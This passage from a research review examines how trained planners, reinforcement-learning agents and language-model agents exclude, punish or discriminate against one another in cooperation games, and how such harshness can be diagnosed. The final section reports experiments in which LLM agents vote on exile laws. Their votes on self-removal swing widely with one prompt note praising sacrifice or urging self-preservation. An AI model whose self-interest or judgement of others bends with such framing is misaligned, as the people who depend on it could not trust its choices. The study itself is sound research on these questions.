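| 168 | 0.02 | 0.9 |
| 180 | 0.10 | 4.4 |
| 190 | 0.32 | 15.4 |
| 195 | 0.57 | 27.9 |
| 200 | 1 | 50 |

Suppose all four players start with 50 units. Three of them return 40 each and the fourth returns nothing, so the pool becomes 1.4 × 120 = 168. The defector's next offer is only 0.9 units, and the other three get 55.7 each. If those three again return 80% of what they receive, the pool rises to about 187 and the defector's offer to about 10.8, so the exclusion has lasted one round. If everyone then returns 80%, the pool fills up and all four are back to 50.

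(Returns have to be whole numbers, so in a real game the three players could not return exactly 80% of 55.7. If each returned 44, the defector's offer would be 8.1, and if each returned 45, it would be 13.6. The formula is very steep near the top.)

The excluded player has no influence over re-entry, which depends on the other three returning more than the pool needs. If those three return only the sustainable 71.4%, the pool goes to 150 and stays there. The defector then gets 0.07 units a round for the rest of the game, which is in effect permanent exclusion. The exclusions in the experiments were therefore short partly because of how much the remaining players returned.

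The rule can also be too forgiving. Suppose the fourth player never returns anything, while the other three keep returning 80%. The pool then rises and falls, and the free rider's offers vary between about 3 and 39 units, averaging about 20 a round. The other three each keep about 11. If all four had returned the sustainable amount, each would have kept 14.3, so the permanent free rider earns more than it would by cooperating. Real players might well stop returning 80% once they noticed, but the formula uses only the last round and the pool, so it cannot distinguish a tenth defection from a first. The second planner had a memory, which may partly explain why it earned more.

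When tested with people in the second experiment, the imitation produced a surplus statistically indistinguishable from the first planner's and a lower Gini coefficient. In the third experiment, players earned more under the second planner than under the interpolating rule, as the table above shows. But outcomes were again more equal under the interpolating rule, which had the lower Gini coefficient in about 76% of comparisons.

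The two rules could produce similar results and still treat the same people differently, so a better check is to compare their offers directly. Oin and colleagues did this for a planner they had trained on simulated networks of overlapping pools. They set each of the planner's inputs to zero in turn and found that its offers depended most on how much each agent had accumulated. They then approximated its offers with a mixture of equal shares, proportional shares and a share reserved for the agent at the centre of each local pool. The weights in this mixture depended on the average wealth of the pool's members.

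Across 40,000 situations, the mixture's shares differed from the planner's by 0.007 on average, about 3% of the average share of 0.2 in a five-member pool. In the poorest pools, where agents were in danger of falling below the minimum they needed to contribute, the error was 0.07, or about a third of an average share. The mixture can therefore fit the planner poorly where exclusion happens, even though its average error is small.

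A simple rule can also be more robust than the planner it came from. Oin and colleagues wrote a second version of the rule, whose weights also depended on how many neighbours the central agent had. They ran it for 20,000 steps on new random networks, although the planner had trained on episodes of only 200 steps. The planner's performance deteriorated on two of the four kinds of network, while the second version kept cooperation high on all four.

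The two research groups' planners responded to scarcity in opposite ways. The pool-game planner became harsher when the pool was low. The planner of Oin and colleagues shared more equally where agents were poorest, giving equal shares a weight of 0.40 in the poorest pools and 0.12 or less elsewhere. One difference is that the pool game has a single stock that can run out for good. In the network game, each agent has its own savings, and the pools are made up of what agents contribute each round. Those pools shrink when agents become too poor to contribute, so there is more to gain from protecting poor agents. An auditor should not assume that every successful rule must become harsher when resources are scarce.

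### Players excluded after a sizeable return

Koster and colleagues describe the planner as temporarily excluding defectors. But a supplementary figure in their preprint shows that, compared with the interpolating rule, both trained planners also excluded players who had just returned a sizeable amount. The figure plots how much the player had returned just before each exclusion in the first three experiments, and covers games with people and with virtual players.

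The interpolating rule cannot do this. While the pool is below its ceiling, the proportional part pays 1.4 units for each unit returned, so the formula becomes

eᵢ = w · R / 4 + (1 − w) · 1.4 · cᵢ

A player who returned 20 units when w was close to 0 gets about 28. Even a player who returned 1 unit gets about 1.4 or more, so under the 1-unit definition the rule can exclude only someone who returned 0. The trained planners are not limited in this way, so the imitation does not accurately describe whom they exclude, even though its effect on total surplus was similar.

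There are several possible reasons for these exclusions, some much fairer than others. One is that a sizeable return may still be a small part of the offer. Twenty units is most of an offer of 25 but only a third of an offer of 60. When the pool is low, a planner can help it grow by moving resources away from players who return less than the others. A unit offered to a player who returns half comes back as 0.7 units, while a unit offered to a player who returns 80% comes back as 1.12. If this explanation is right, the excluded players were contributing, but too little to sustain the pool.

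The planners also had a memory of earlier rounds, so they might have punished a player for several earlier defections even after the player returned a lot. Such a delayed punishment would be confusing, because it would arrive just as the player had started to cooperate.

The exclusions may also have had little to do with what the player deserved. A planner that maximises total surplus could raise its score by leaving someone out for a round or two while the pool recovered, and whom it chose might not matter much. Or the network may have made mistakes that reduced the surplus too little for training to remove them.

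Only some of these cases would be wrongful exclusions, in which the planner excluded people who were contributing what they could. All players in this game could return their whole offer, so someone who returned half could have done more. The clearest problem would be a player whom the planner excluded even though they had returned at least 71.4%, the share that sustains the pool, and had not recently defected. Koster and colleagues have published their data and analysis code, so anyone can count such cases. That count would be a better measure of the planner's fairness than the surplus or the length of a typical exclusion.

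### Which rule the players preferred

After the second and third experiments, players rated the rule they had just played under. They scored their agreement with eight statements on a five-point scale, such as that the policy was fair, that it was easy to understand and that they would like to play with it again. Koster and colleagues report that players clearly preferred the interpolating rule, rating it fairer, easier to understand and better at encouraging cooperation, although the second planner had earned their groups more.

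The study can't show why players gave these ratings. Players under the interpolating rule had read that everyone would get something when the pool was large, and that the biggest contributors would get more when it was small. Players under a trained planner had read only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. It would be surprising if they found the second explanation easier to understand. The interpolating rule also produced more equal earnings, and it never excluded someone who had just made a sizeable return. Any of these differences could account for the ratings.

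Each player also experienced only one rule, so nobody chose between them directly. A fairer test of the rules would give both groups equally detailed explanations. That is hard to do for a neural network, because even its designers have to infer how it behaves. This difficulty is a practical argument for the simple interpolating rule, since people whom that rule excludes can find out why and check the arithmetic.

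### A milder planner in a network game

The planner that McKee and colleagues trained to suggest links treated defectors differently. Their game had 16 players connected in a network and lasted 15 rounds. In each round, a player chose to cooperate, which cost 0.05 per neighbour and gave each neighbour 0.1, or to defect, which cost nothing. The planner then suggested links to make or break.

The researchers compared the trained planner with three alternatives. One never changed the network, and another suggested random changes. The third, cooperative clustering, separated defectors from cooperators and then connected cooperators to one another. About 70% of players cooperated in the first round.

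| Planner | Groups | Cooperation in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Trained planner | 13 | 77.7% |
| Cooperative clustering | 11 | 61.2% |
| Random suggestions | 13 | 57.0% |
| Fixed network | 11 | 42.8% |

To read the rule, McKee and colleagues grouped the planner's suggestions by what the two players had just done. The planner almost always suggested linking two cooperators, and always suggested breaking a link between two defectors. When one player had cooperated and the other had defected, it suggested making 58% of the missing links and breaking 50% of the existing ones.

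As a result, defectors ended up in small neighbourhoods made up almost entirely of cooperators, while cooperators had large, mixed neighbourhoods. Even this rule became more protective of cooperators as the game went on. The average defector received 1.4 suggestions per round to connect with a cooperator in the first four rounds, but only 0.9 in the last four. The planner also suggested more breaks between cooperators and defectors in those last rounds.

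Under the planner's rule, defectors' average payoff never fell below that of cooperators, which rules out the usual account that people start cooperating because defection has stopped paying. For instance, a defector with four cooperating neighbours earns 0.4 in a round, while a cooperator with ten neighbours, eight of whom cooperate, earns 0.8 but pays 0.5, leaving 0.3. McKee and colleagues think that people copied the cooperation around them, perhaps out of a sense of fairness or a wish to conform. It is not known whether they would keep doing so much beyond 15 rounds, with defectors still earning at least as much.

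They also tested their reading of the rule more thoroughly than Koster and colleagues did. First they wrote a simple imitation of the planner that based its suggestions on the two players' last choices and the round number. For example, it suggested breaking a link between a cooperator and a defector with a probability of 4.8% in the first round and 72.2% in the last. In 14 new groups, the imitation supported cooperation about as well as the trained planner.

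The trained planner had produced unusually dense networks, so people may have cooperated simply because they had many links. To test this, the researchers built one planner that matched this density while ignoring what players did, and another that connected people as much as possible. Cooperation fell under both. A similar check in the pool game would use a planner that excludes people as often and for as long as the trained one, but picks them at random. If the pool recovered just as well, the trained planner's choice of whom to exclude would hardly matter.

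Some of the planner's mildness probably comes from the game. A link between a cooperator and a defector adds 0.05 to the group's total each round, because the defector gains 0.1 and the cooperator loses 0.05. The planner was scored on both the players' capital and the quality of its suggestions, so breaking such a link immediately lowered the capital part of its score. In the pool game, whatever a defector keeps leaves the shared stock, and when the pool is low the planner can make it grow faster by giving those units to someone else. The network game has no shared stock for a defector to run down, so the planner has more room to wait for a defector to change.

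The planner also had less power than the pool-game planner, which could cut a player's offer to almost nothing without anyone's consent. This planner could only advise, and a player could refuse to give up a link.

The simulated players that the network planner practised on may matter even more. Their chance of cooperating depended on a fixed disposition, the number of neighbours they had, and how many of those neighbours cooperated, but not on their earnings. Losing income from a broken link therefore could not itself change a simulated defector's behaviour, so the planner could only learn where to place people, not how to use lost income as a threat. The pool game's virtual players received the offers, so they could imitate people who contributed more after a bad one.

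The real players' behaviour shows that placing defectors among cooperators can work, but it doesn't show that a harsher planner would have done worse. The clustering rule was harsher and did worse, but it was handwritten, and training might have found a better harsh rule. A direct test would be to retrain the network planner on simulated players who also respond to lost income, changing nothing else. If the new planner cut defectors off sooner, the first planner's mildness would have come largely from the simulated players it was trained on.

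## Finding out why learning agents become harsh to one another

Agents can learn to exclude one another without a planner or any instruction to enforce a rule. The pool-game planner could raise its score by readmitting people, but agents that learn only from their own rewards have no reason to let a rival back in. Their harshness can have several causes, and each needs a different remedy.

### Plenty, collapse and recovery

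In the apple-gathering game of Perolat and colleagues, twelve agents share a map. The chance that an apple regrows at an empty spot depends on how many apples remain close by:

| Apples nearby | Chance of regrowth per step |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 or 2 | 1% |
| 3 or 4 | 5% |
| 5 or more | 10% |

Agents that strip a patch completely therefore destroy it until the game resets, after 1,000 steps.

Training went through three phases. In the first, which lasted about 900 episodes, apples remained plentiful. The agents began by moving at random and slowly learned where the apples were. They also stopped using the beam that removes a rival for 25 steps, since it brought them no benefit.

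Then they became so good at harvesting that they picked the map bare about halfway through each episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.

The recovery began around episode 1,500. Agents learned that when apples were very scarce, removing a rival left more for them, and they gradually started doing it when apples were less scarce too. They removed one another more and more often, yet the total harvest rose until it slightly exceeded its original level. Perolat and colleagues attribute the rise to fewer agents harvesting at any moment. Each removal lasts 2.5% of an episode, so keeping three agents away on average would take 120 removals per episode.

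When the researchers trained agents without the beam, the agents often ran out of apples before the episode ended. So the ability to exclude helped preserve the apples. But this isn't deterrence in the usual sense, because the apples could recover even if no agent ever learned that greed led to removal.

The agents also became harsher than was good for the group. After 3,000 episodes, an agent earned more with a policy that used the beam than with one that did not, however many of the others used it. If every agent follows that incentive, they all use the beam, but the average harvest was highest when seven of the agents did not. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, a 2026 paper that uses the same game, still describes the three phases as typical and says that too much tagging lowers the group's long-term productivity.

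### Territories and unequal maps

Perolat and colleagues gave the beam to only one of the twelve agents to see whether it could learn to keep others out of an area. That agent settled in a small part of the map, removed agents that came near, and harvested slowly enough for its apples to regrow. The other eleven generally exhausted the rest of the map. Although the agent with the beam used less land, it collected more apples than they did.

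An agent with its own territory benefits from restraint because the apples it leaves on the tree will still be there for it later. In a separate test, an agent alone on a map also learned to harvest sustainably. On shared ground, another agent soon takes whatever a careful one leaves.

The researchers then gave all twelve agents the beam and compared maps with the same number and arrangement of apples but different walls. Inequality was higher when each region had a single entrance than when regions had several entrances or no walls. On the single-entrance map, the first agent to learn how to keep others out did much better until the others caught up. On another map, where apples grew faster in one region, the others never caught up. An early lead in learning could therefore last, even though all the agents had the same abilities.

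Excluding others may also become one agent's role. *Investigating the Impact of Subgraph Social Structure Preference on the Strategic Behavior* (2026) describes a similar harvesting game in which agents had a built-in preference for certain neighbours. In tightly connected alliances, one member typically used the beam about three times as often as its allies, a difference that a group average would not show.

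Learning agents can also share work instead of forming territories. In *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had groups of five people gather apples that grew only if somebody cleaned a river. People failed to cooperate when they were anonymous, but when they could recognise one another they took turns cleaning. Learning agents did the same once the researchers gave them an internal reward for maintaining a good reputation. The comparison with Perolat and colleagues is loose, because a river that everyone depends on is harder to fence off than a patch of apples. But the result suggests that harshness depends partly on what agents know about one another and what they gain from cooperating.

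### Rewards for punishing

Selfish agents may exclude rivals readily and still never learn to punish defectors, because punishing has a cost and everyone benefits when somebody else does it. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023), in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, tested this with groups of five agents playing repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Punishing cost 10 points. When punishing a defector brought back 7 points, no population learned to punish or to cooperate, even with reputations and a choice of partners. When it brought back 12, every type of population learned to cooperate. (Language-model agents that negotiate rules may avoid such punishment too. *Internal vs. External* (2026) reports that none of 30 deliberating groups proposed it.)

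Designers therefore often add a reward for punishing, which can itself cause harshness. Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, tested several training methods in the Coin Game. Each of the two agents earns 1 point for any coin it picks up, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Under a method that rewarded agents for punishing in line with the group, both agents ended up punishing every action, and neither learned to collect coins.

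That method is the Classifier Norm Model, which Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) introduced in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*. Each agent trains a classifier on a public record of punishments. The classifier estimates the probability P that the group would punish the behaviour in view. An agent that punishes then receives

+α if P ≥ 0.5, or −β if P < 0.5

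and an agent that does not punish receives no bonus or penalty.

A likely reason for the failure in the Coin Game is that the bonus can reinforce early habits of punishment. If two agents happen to punish most things early on, each classifier learns that most things deserve punishment, and from then on every punishment earns α. With only two agents, there are no others to correct them.

In the games that Vinitsky and colleagues tested, the same idea raised the group's earnings. The agents punished as often as before in one game and more often in the other, so the gain must have come from changes in whom they punished or when. The researchers had set β to twice α and stopped training the classifiers after an early period. When they continued the training, earnings rose sharply and then fell back. They suggest that cooperators may still have received some punishment through random exploration,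 which the classifiers then learned to recommend, or that the classifiers may have forgotten how to treat defection once it had become rare. Tang and colleagues took their version of the method from a later paper, so different settings may account for some of the difference in results.

Even accurate enforcement can support a bad rule. In one game studied by Vinitsky and colleagues, berries of a given colour grew faster the more of the field that colour occupied, so agents gained by agreeing on which colour to plant. Half of them got twice as much reward from red berries as from other colours, and the other half preferred green. No agent preferred blue, yet some groups settled on it and punished agents that planted anything else.

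An arbitrary rule can also be useful. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) trained agents to forage among 24 kinds of berry, one of them poisonous. Eating a forbidden berry left a mark on an agent that the others could see. In some groups only the poisonous berry was forbidden, while in others a harmless one was too. Some groups with the single rule went back to punishing unmarked agents, but groups with the extra rule did not, probably because they had more practice at enforcement. The extra rule raised total earnings only in the middle of training.

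A simple calculation shows how such rewards can encourage accuracy. If punishing costs k, and brings in b only when the target has broken the rule, it pays on average when the chance q that the target is guilty satisfies

q > k / b

In the berry game, k was 20 and b was 35, so punishing was worthwhile when q was above 57%. In the version of Dasgupta and Musolesi's game where agents learned to cooperate, the threshold was 83%. If a designer rewards agents for every punishment, regardless of the target, and the reward is larger than what they lose by punishing, agents gain by punishing everyone.

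But a high threshold does not guarantee accuracy. In Dasgupta and Musolesi's experiments, agents that could punish their own partners often punished cooperators early on, then learned to stop. When agents judged interactions between others, cooperation rose sooner and higher, but some punishment of cooperators continued to the end. The researchers suggest that defectors became rare before every agent had learned whom to punish. More practice with defectors might correct this kind of harshness without changing the rewards.

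A designer can also avoid the problem by deciding in advance which behaviour to punish. *LMFPPO-UBP* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) penalizes each defector in proportion to its number of cooperating neighbours. Cooperators lose nothing and cannot be penalized by mistake, but somebody has to define defection beforehand. Sanctions may be unnecessary where designers control agents' motivations. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), agents learned and maintained shared norms by watching one another, without punishment.

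### Punishment that changes nothing

Tang and colleagues designed a method, Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation, to avoid rewarding agents for punishing and to avoid pointless punishment. Each agent first trains a network to predict which actions by another agent would reduce its own reward most. An action counts as defection if the network gives it a higher probability than it would have if all actions were equally likely. The worse the action, the more reward the punished agent loses, and the punisher loses a proportional amount.

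The agent then checks whether punishment is working. It divides time into windows and counts how many past windows failed to reduce the other agent's defection. The probability of punishing the next defection is

p = 1 − (ineffective windows / past windows)

For example, if punishment failed in six of eight windows, p falls to 25%. Windows where defection was already very rare do not count as failures.

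The fines also have to add up to more than a player gains by withholding a coin. In the public goods game of Tang and colleagues, with five players, 1 coin each and a multiplier of 3, that gain is 0.4. If each of the other four imposes a fine of δ, contributing pays when

4δ > 0.4, or δ > 0.1

In simulations, agents reached full cooperation when δ was 0.3 or higher, at every level of loss to the punisher that the researchers tried. At 0.2, they did so only if the punisher lost fairly little. For the main test in this game, the researchers set δ to 0.7. Four punishers could then take 2.8 from a defector, seven times what the defector had gained, so fines much milder than these would probably have been enough.

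Tang and colleagues compared their method with seven others:

- IA2C trains each agent on its own reward.
- LOLA takes into account how other agents will learn.
- SI rewards agents for influencing what others do.
- D3C gradually mixes the agents' rewards together.
- RL Punish trains a separate punishment network on the group's total reward.
- LPOLA and the Classifier Norm Model pay agents extra for punishing.

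The first four also had a punishing action, but no bonus for using it. Adaptive punishment did best overall in four grid games. D3C did well in the smaller games but worse than IA2C in the one with twelve agents. LPOLA did worse than IA2C in three of the four, because agents pursued the bonus at the expense of the game.

The researchers removed parts of their method one at a time to find out which ones mattered. The table gives the group's total reward from each game.

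| Game | Full method | Always punishes detected defection | Untrained defection detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 24.6 | 24.6 | 0.0 |
| Clearing snow | 119.6 | 119.5 | 31.8 |
| Hunting stags | 19.0 | 19.0 | 0.0 |
| Foraging | 439.3 | 438.8 | 60.6 |

Recognising defection was essential, but the adjustable probability seems to make almost no difference, because these agents were playing against copies of themselves that soon learned not to defect, leaving little to punish. Against a scripted player that always defected, agents without the adjustment kept punishing at a high rate, while agents with it punished less and less. The totals in the table also leave out fines and the cost of imposing them. A good score against copies therefore doesn't show that agents will stop punishing when it is useless.

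Giving up on punishment would let a free rider who holds out long enough escape most of it. It would also spare someone who cannot contribute, but only after a series of fines that could not have changed anything.

### Judging by a visible marker

In the berry-planting game of Vinitsky and colleagues, an agent's colour showed what it had last planted, so other agents could use colour to judge its conduct. Problems arise when a marker only happened to coincide with bad behaviour during training.

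In *Statistical Discrimination in Learning Agents* (2021), Duéñez-Guzmán, McKee and colleagues studied this with boat races. Six players form pairs, and partners who paddle together cross the river quickly to reach apples. A player can instead flail, which slows the boat and penalises a partner who is paddling. Each player is purple or teal and has a small badge that identifies it within the episode.

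The researchers trained each learner among 20 agents with fixed behaviour, half of them paddlers and half purple. They varied only how strongly colour went with paddling. Then they tested the learner among unfamiliar agents whose colour said nothing about how they rowed, and counted its partners by colour and behaviour. With p for purple, t for teal, c for cooperator and d for defector, their discrimination index is

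D = |N_pc − N_tc| + |N_pd − N_td| − |N_pc − N_pd| − |N_tc − N_td|

where N is the number of rides with each kind of partner. Suppose a learner rides 20 times each with purple cooperators and purple defectors, and 5 times each with the two teal kinds. D is then 30, because the learner chose by colour and ignored behaviour. If it instead rode 20 times with each kind of cooperator and 5 times with each kind of defector, D would be −30. Random choice usually gives a value between −10 and 10.

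The more closely colour had predicted behaviour in training, the more the learners chose by colour in the test. Memory and repeated contact helped, as these averages show:

| Learner | Races per episode | D in first race | D in last race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without memory | 2 | 17.8 | 21.4 |
| With memory | 2 | 17.8 | 14.1 |
| Without memory | 8 | 8.7 | 13.2 |
| With memory | 8 | 6.8 | 4.6 |

However, even the learners with memory did not reliably pick cooperators by the last race, although they could have watched how everyone rowed.

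This discrimination reduced the reward of the agents that practised it. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues give formulas for a simplified game in which an agent earns 3 when both partners cooperate and 0 when it cooperates with a defector. If half of the preferred colour cooperate, an agent that chooses by colour and never leaves a bad partner earns 12 over eight rounds. An agent that chooses by colour but leaves defectors earns 21, and one that watches everybody and then picks known cooperators earns 22.5. The trained learners behaved most like the first. Training on reward alone therefore does not reliably remove discrimination, even when the agent would earn more without it.

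Language-model agents can favour a group even when its label predicts nothing. In *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026), agents sorted into arbitrary groups allocated more to their own group, though the difference largely disappeared when they believed the other group was human. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) points out that earlier studies of repeated interaction did not separate the effect of a label from the effect of how its bearers had behaved. The distinction affects which remedy would work, because a less biased training community would help the boat racers but not agents that already favour a meaningless label.

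The effect of a small bias may also depend on how many agents share it. In *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems*, Neirotti, Citton and Vicente (2026) simulated agents that learned whom to trust, and gave some of them a bias based on arbitrary labels. Depending on the strength of the bias and the share of agents that had it, the population could end up divided along the labels, divided in a way that ignored them, or even favouring the other group. Because the researchers introduced the bias themselves, their model explains how discrimination spreads but not where it first comes from.

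### Ostracism reinforces cooperation but does not start it

Exclusion can also be a form of self-defence. In *Deconstructing Cooperation and Ostracism via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ueshima, Omidshafiei and Shirado (2023) studied two agents that each learned whether to cooperate and whether to stay connected. When both cooperated, each got 1 point, and when both defected, each got 0. If only one defected, the defector got 2 and the cooperator lost 1. Disconnected agents got 0.

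A cooperator therefore gains from a connection only if the other agent cooperates more than half the time. A defector never loses by connecting, so it has no reason to ostracise anyone.

The results fit this account. When both agents learned from scratch, they ended in mutual defection, and stayed connected about equally often whether the other had cooperated or defected. The researchers then made one agent always cooperate but let it learn whom to connect to. When the agents could change the connection at every step, this agent connected 63.4% of the time after the other cooperated and 39.9% after a defection. Cooperation arose, declined for a while and then recovered. When the agents could change the connection only at every second step, cooperation collapsed.

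Next, the researchers built ostracism into one agent and let it learn whether to cooperate, but cooperation never became established. The agent disconnected from defectors but was free to defect itself, so the other agent had no cooperation to lose. A tit-for-tat agent usually led to mutual cooperation without learning to ostracise defectors. In this game, ostracism protected cooperation once some agent was already cooperating.

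In larger groups, ostracism may not protect cooperation. *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026) describes agents that learned to choose partners and generally avoided defectors. A defector that no other agent chose still played against the partner it had chosen, and only had to learn to exploit that one agent. Cooperators were chosen often, so they had to learn to respond to many partners at once, including defectors. Being avoided could therefore make defection easier to learn, and mutual cooperation did not always prevail.

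### Checks for the cause of harshness

One check is to disable the punishing action and train the agents again from scratch. Blocking it only after training would show how much the trained agents depend on it, but not what they would have learned without it. If the retrained group does equally well, it did not need the punishment. If it does worse, as in the apple game, punishment may have deterred greed or just reduced the number of harvesters. To tell which, a tester can remove agents at random, as often and for as long as the original agents removed one another. If the apples recover just as well, it hardly mattered which agents were removed.

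This kind of test can change more than the tester intends. Ueshima and colleagues stopped their agents from learning whom to connect to, and cooperation almost disappeared. But the agents then connected at random, so they met only 25% of the time and had fewer chances to learn to cooperate. A fair comparison would keep the amount of contact the same.

The next check is to set any bonus for punishing to zero and retrain. The tester should record the reward from the game, the bonus for punishing and the losses from punishment separately, because a high total may consist mostly of bonuses. If punishment disappears, the bonus was sustaining it. The punishment may still be useful, since Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents failed to cooperate when they gained nothing by punishing defectors. A further run can keep the bonus but increase the penalty for punishing cooperators.

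Varying scarcity helps separate competition from enforcement. The tester can change how fast the resource regrows while keeping the behaviour of scripted neighbours the same. If agents remove careful neighbours more often when food is short, they are probably competing for it. The test should cover several stages of training, since the apple gatherers first attacked one another in extreme scarcity and only later when apples were more plentiful. Harshness that persists when there is plenty for everyone needs another explanation, such as a bonus, a marker or a habit left over from earlier training.

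Finally, the tester should measure whether an agent punishes others for defecting or merely for being nearby, by comparing the percentage of defectors within range that it punishes with the percentage of cooperators. The share of punishments that hit defectors is misleading because it also depends on how common defectors are. Suppose 1,000 agents come within range, 800 of them defectors, and the agent punishes 80 defectors and 20 cooperators. Although 80% of its punishments hit defectors, it punished 10% of each group, so it was not distinguishing between them.

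When contributions vary in size, regressing punishment received on the amount contributed also shows whether punishment falls on low or high contributors. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) used this method on language models playing a public goods game. For models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, the slope was positive, so players who gave more received more punishment. A model with 32 billion parameters punished low contributors instead.

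Scripted partners can show what the punisher is reacting to. Two partners that behave identically but have different colours test for discrimination, and a partner that always defects tests whether punishment stops when it has no effect. The tester should switch off random exploration first, because they could easily mistake random punishments for a learned habit. Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents, for example, made at least 20% of their punishment decisions at random throughout training. The tester should also calculate punishment rates for each agent separately, in case one of them does most of the punishing.

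## Rules that language-model agents write, vote on and enforce

The agents in the previous section began by acting at random and became harsh in response to their rewards. Language-model agents are trained before the game starts, first on large amounts of text and then to follow instructions. In the studies below, playing doesn't change their networks. They read the rules and the history of the game as text and reply with a decision. Any harshness therefore comes from dispositions they already had and from how the prompt describes the situation. A tester can't find its cause by removing a reward and retraining, but can change one sentence of the prompt and see whether the agents' behavior changes. These agents can also write rules as computer code, which people can read.

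### A fishery that makes its own laws

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) had five agents play GovSim-SelfGovern, a game in which they govern a fishery. After each round's catch, the remaining fish double in number, up to the lake's capacity. Each agent needs 7 units a round. An agent that catches less must make up the difference from its savings, or it starves and leaves the game permanently. A game lasts up to 12 rounds.

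A full lake can supply half its capacity every round without shrinking, and the five agents together need 35 units. Rehm compared three levels of scarcity:

- Under abundance, the capacity stays at 100, so the lake can supply 50 units a round.
- Under duress, it falls from 100 to 65. The lake can then supply only 32.5 units a round, so all five survive only if they save some of the early surplus.
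- Under fatal scarcity, it falls to 56. The lake can then supply 28 units, enough for four agents but not five.

After each round's catch, the agents talk and may propose laws, written as short Python programs. A law can limit catches, move savings between agents or remove members. Software runs each proposal on a copy of the game and returns faulty ones to the agents that wrote them to fix. Voters see a one-sentence summary of each valid proposal and a list of its immediate effects. A law that wins a majority then runs automatically every round.

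Rehm tested eight models, two from each of four developers: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Nano and Mini, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 122B and Flash, and Mistral's Large 3 and Small 4. One model played all five agents in each game, and each condition had 40 games. The table shows how many games lasted all 12 rounds without anyone starving.

| Scarcity | Without laws | With laws |
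|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Duress | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity | 0.0% | 2.5% |

The gain under abundance was not statistically significant once Rehm corrected for multiple tests (p = 0.21), and the laws made no significant difference at the other two levels.

This measure does not count exile as starvation. The 2.5% in the bottom row is a single game, in which the agents voted to remove four of the five members. When Rehm let the models reason at length before answering, 11 of 40 games under fatal scarcity succeeded, all by removing members. Giving the community a shared reserve of 100 units also produced 11 successes, but all five agents remained in ten of those games.

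### Why exile laws failed

The agents often proposed removing members. They seldom agreed to do it, as these figures for 2,171 proposals at all three levels show:

| Type of law | Share of proposals | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Catch limit | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Exile, preview names a victim | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Exile, preview removes nobody yet | 4.5% | 7.1% |

Almost all exile laws targeted agents by a condition rather than by name, so authors learned from the preview whom their own law would remove. Under fatal scarcity, authors that had not reasoned at length voted for their own exile laws 66% of the time when the preview listed only other agents, but 19% of the time when it listed the author. Self-interest can't fully explain the votes, because the agents that a law would have spared voted for it only 18% of the time.

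When Rehm let a single agent enact laws without a vote, the agent enacted all 32 exile proposals, yet only 15% of games succeeded, so the vote was not the only obstacle to survival. Removals may often have come too late. All seven games with a first removal in the first three rounds succeeded, but only one of the six with a first removal in the seventh round or later did. These are very few games, and communities that acted early may already have been in better shape.

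Agents proposed exile much less often when they had a shared reserve. Exile laws fell from 147 of 631 proposals to 49 of 824, and none of the 15 that named a victim passed. Agents had less reason to exile anyone because the reserve could cover the lake's shortfall for the whole game. At its lowest capacity, the lake falls 7 units short each round, so the reserve's 100 units would last 14 rounds, longer than the game. But the agents still had to pass a law to distribute the reserve. Qwen 3.5 Flash did so in all five of its games, while neither GPT model did in any.

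### How the ballot presented the removal

Exile laws passed more often when the exile was set for the future, but those laws may also have differed in other ways. Rehm therefore took one law from a recorded game and varied only the timing of the exile. The same eight models cast 2,382 usable votes on the different versions.

The law won 8.3% of votes when the preview named an agent that it would remove immediately, and 54.7% when it would remove an agent only if the stock later fell to 10. Rehm also wrote matching versions that protected the agent instead of removing it, which won 60.1% and 63.0%, respectively. Removal therefore lowered approval by 52 percentage points when it was immediate, but by only 8 when it was deferred.

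The summary mentioned the deferred removal, and so did two-thirds of the reasons voters gave for their votes, so they had not overlooked it. When voters saw the full code instead of the summary, 80% of their reasons mentioned the removal. Approval of the deferred version was lower with the code, at 35.4%, but still far higher than the 4.2% for the immediate version.

A follow-up experiment separated the effect of the name from the effect of the delay:

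| Removal | Victim unnamed | Victim named |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 15.0% | 9.3% |
| Deferred | 55.0% | 33.0% |

Delaying a removal affected approval more than naming the victim did. Naming the victim of a deferred removal cut approval from 53.8% to 15.3% when the victim was the voter, but only from 56.1% to 50.6% when it was someone else.

Some of the preference for deferred removal may be reasonable, since the removal might never happen. Only 24 of the 66 deferred exile laws that agents enacted were in games that went on to remove a member, compared with 28 of the 31 laws that named a victim. Even so, an agent could pass an unpopular removal by attaching a condition that is not yet met. The models also varied widely. Claude Haiku 4.5 approved the deferred version in all 60 of its votes and the named one in none, while GPT-5.4 Nano rejected nearly all of both.

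Short notes in the prompt could change votes just as much. In a separate experiment with 5,760 votes, Rehm used a simpler law that removed one named agent. Under fatal scarcity, agents accepted their own removal 34% of the time. With a note praising sacrifice for the community, they accepted it 91% of the time, and with a note telling them to put their own survival first, 2.5%. (The first note also promised that sacrifice would be rewarded, so it tested more than a sense of duty.)

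Another note required due process: a documented violation, public evidence and a prior warning before any removal. It cut approval of removing a peer by 28 points, from 50.0% to 22.5%. A note that the removed agent would not survive long cut approval by only 10 points. Rehm concludes that procedure deterred the agents more than harm to a peer did. But the comparison is uneven, because the due-process note meant that the proposed removal broke the rules, while the other only described its consequences. Over a fifth of votes still approved a removal that the rules forbade, which is perhaps more worrying.

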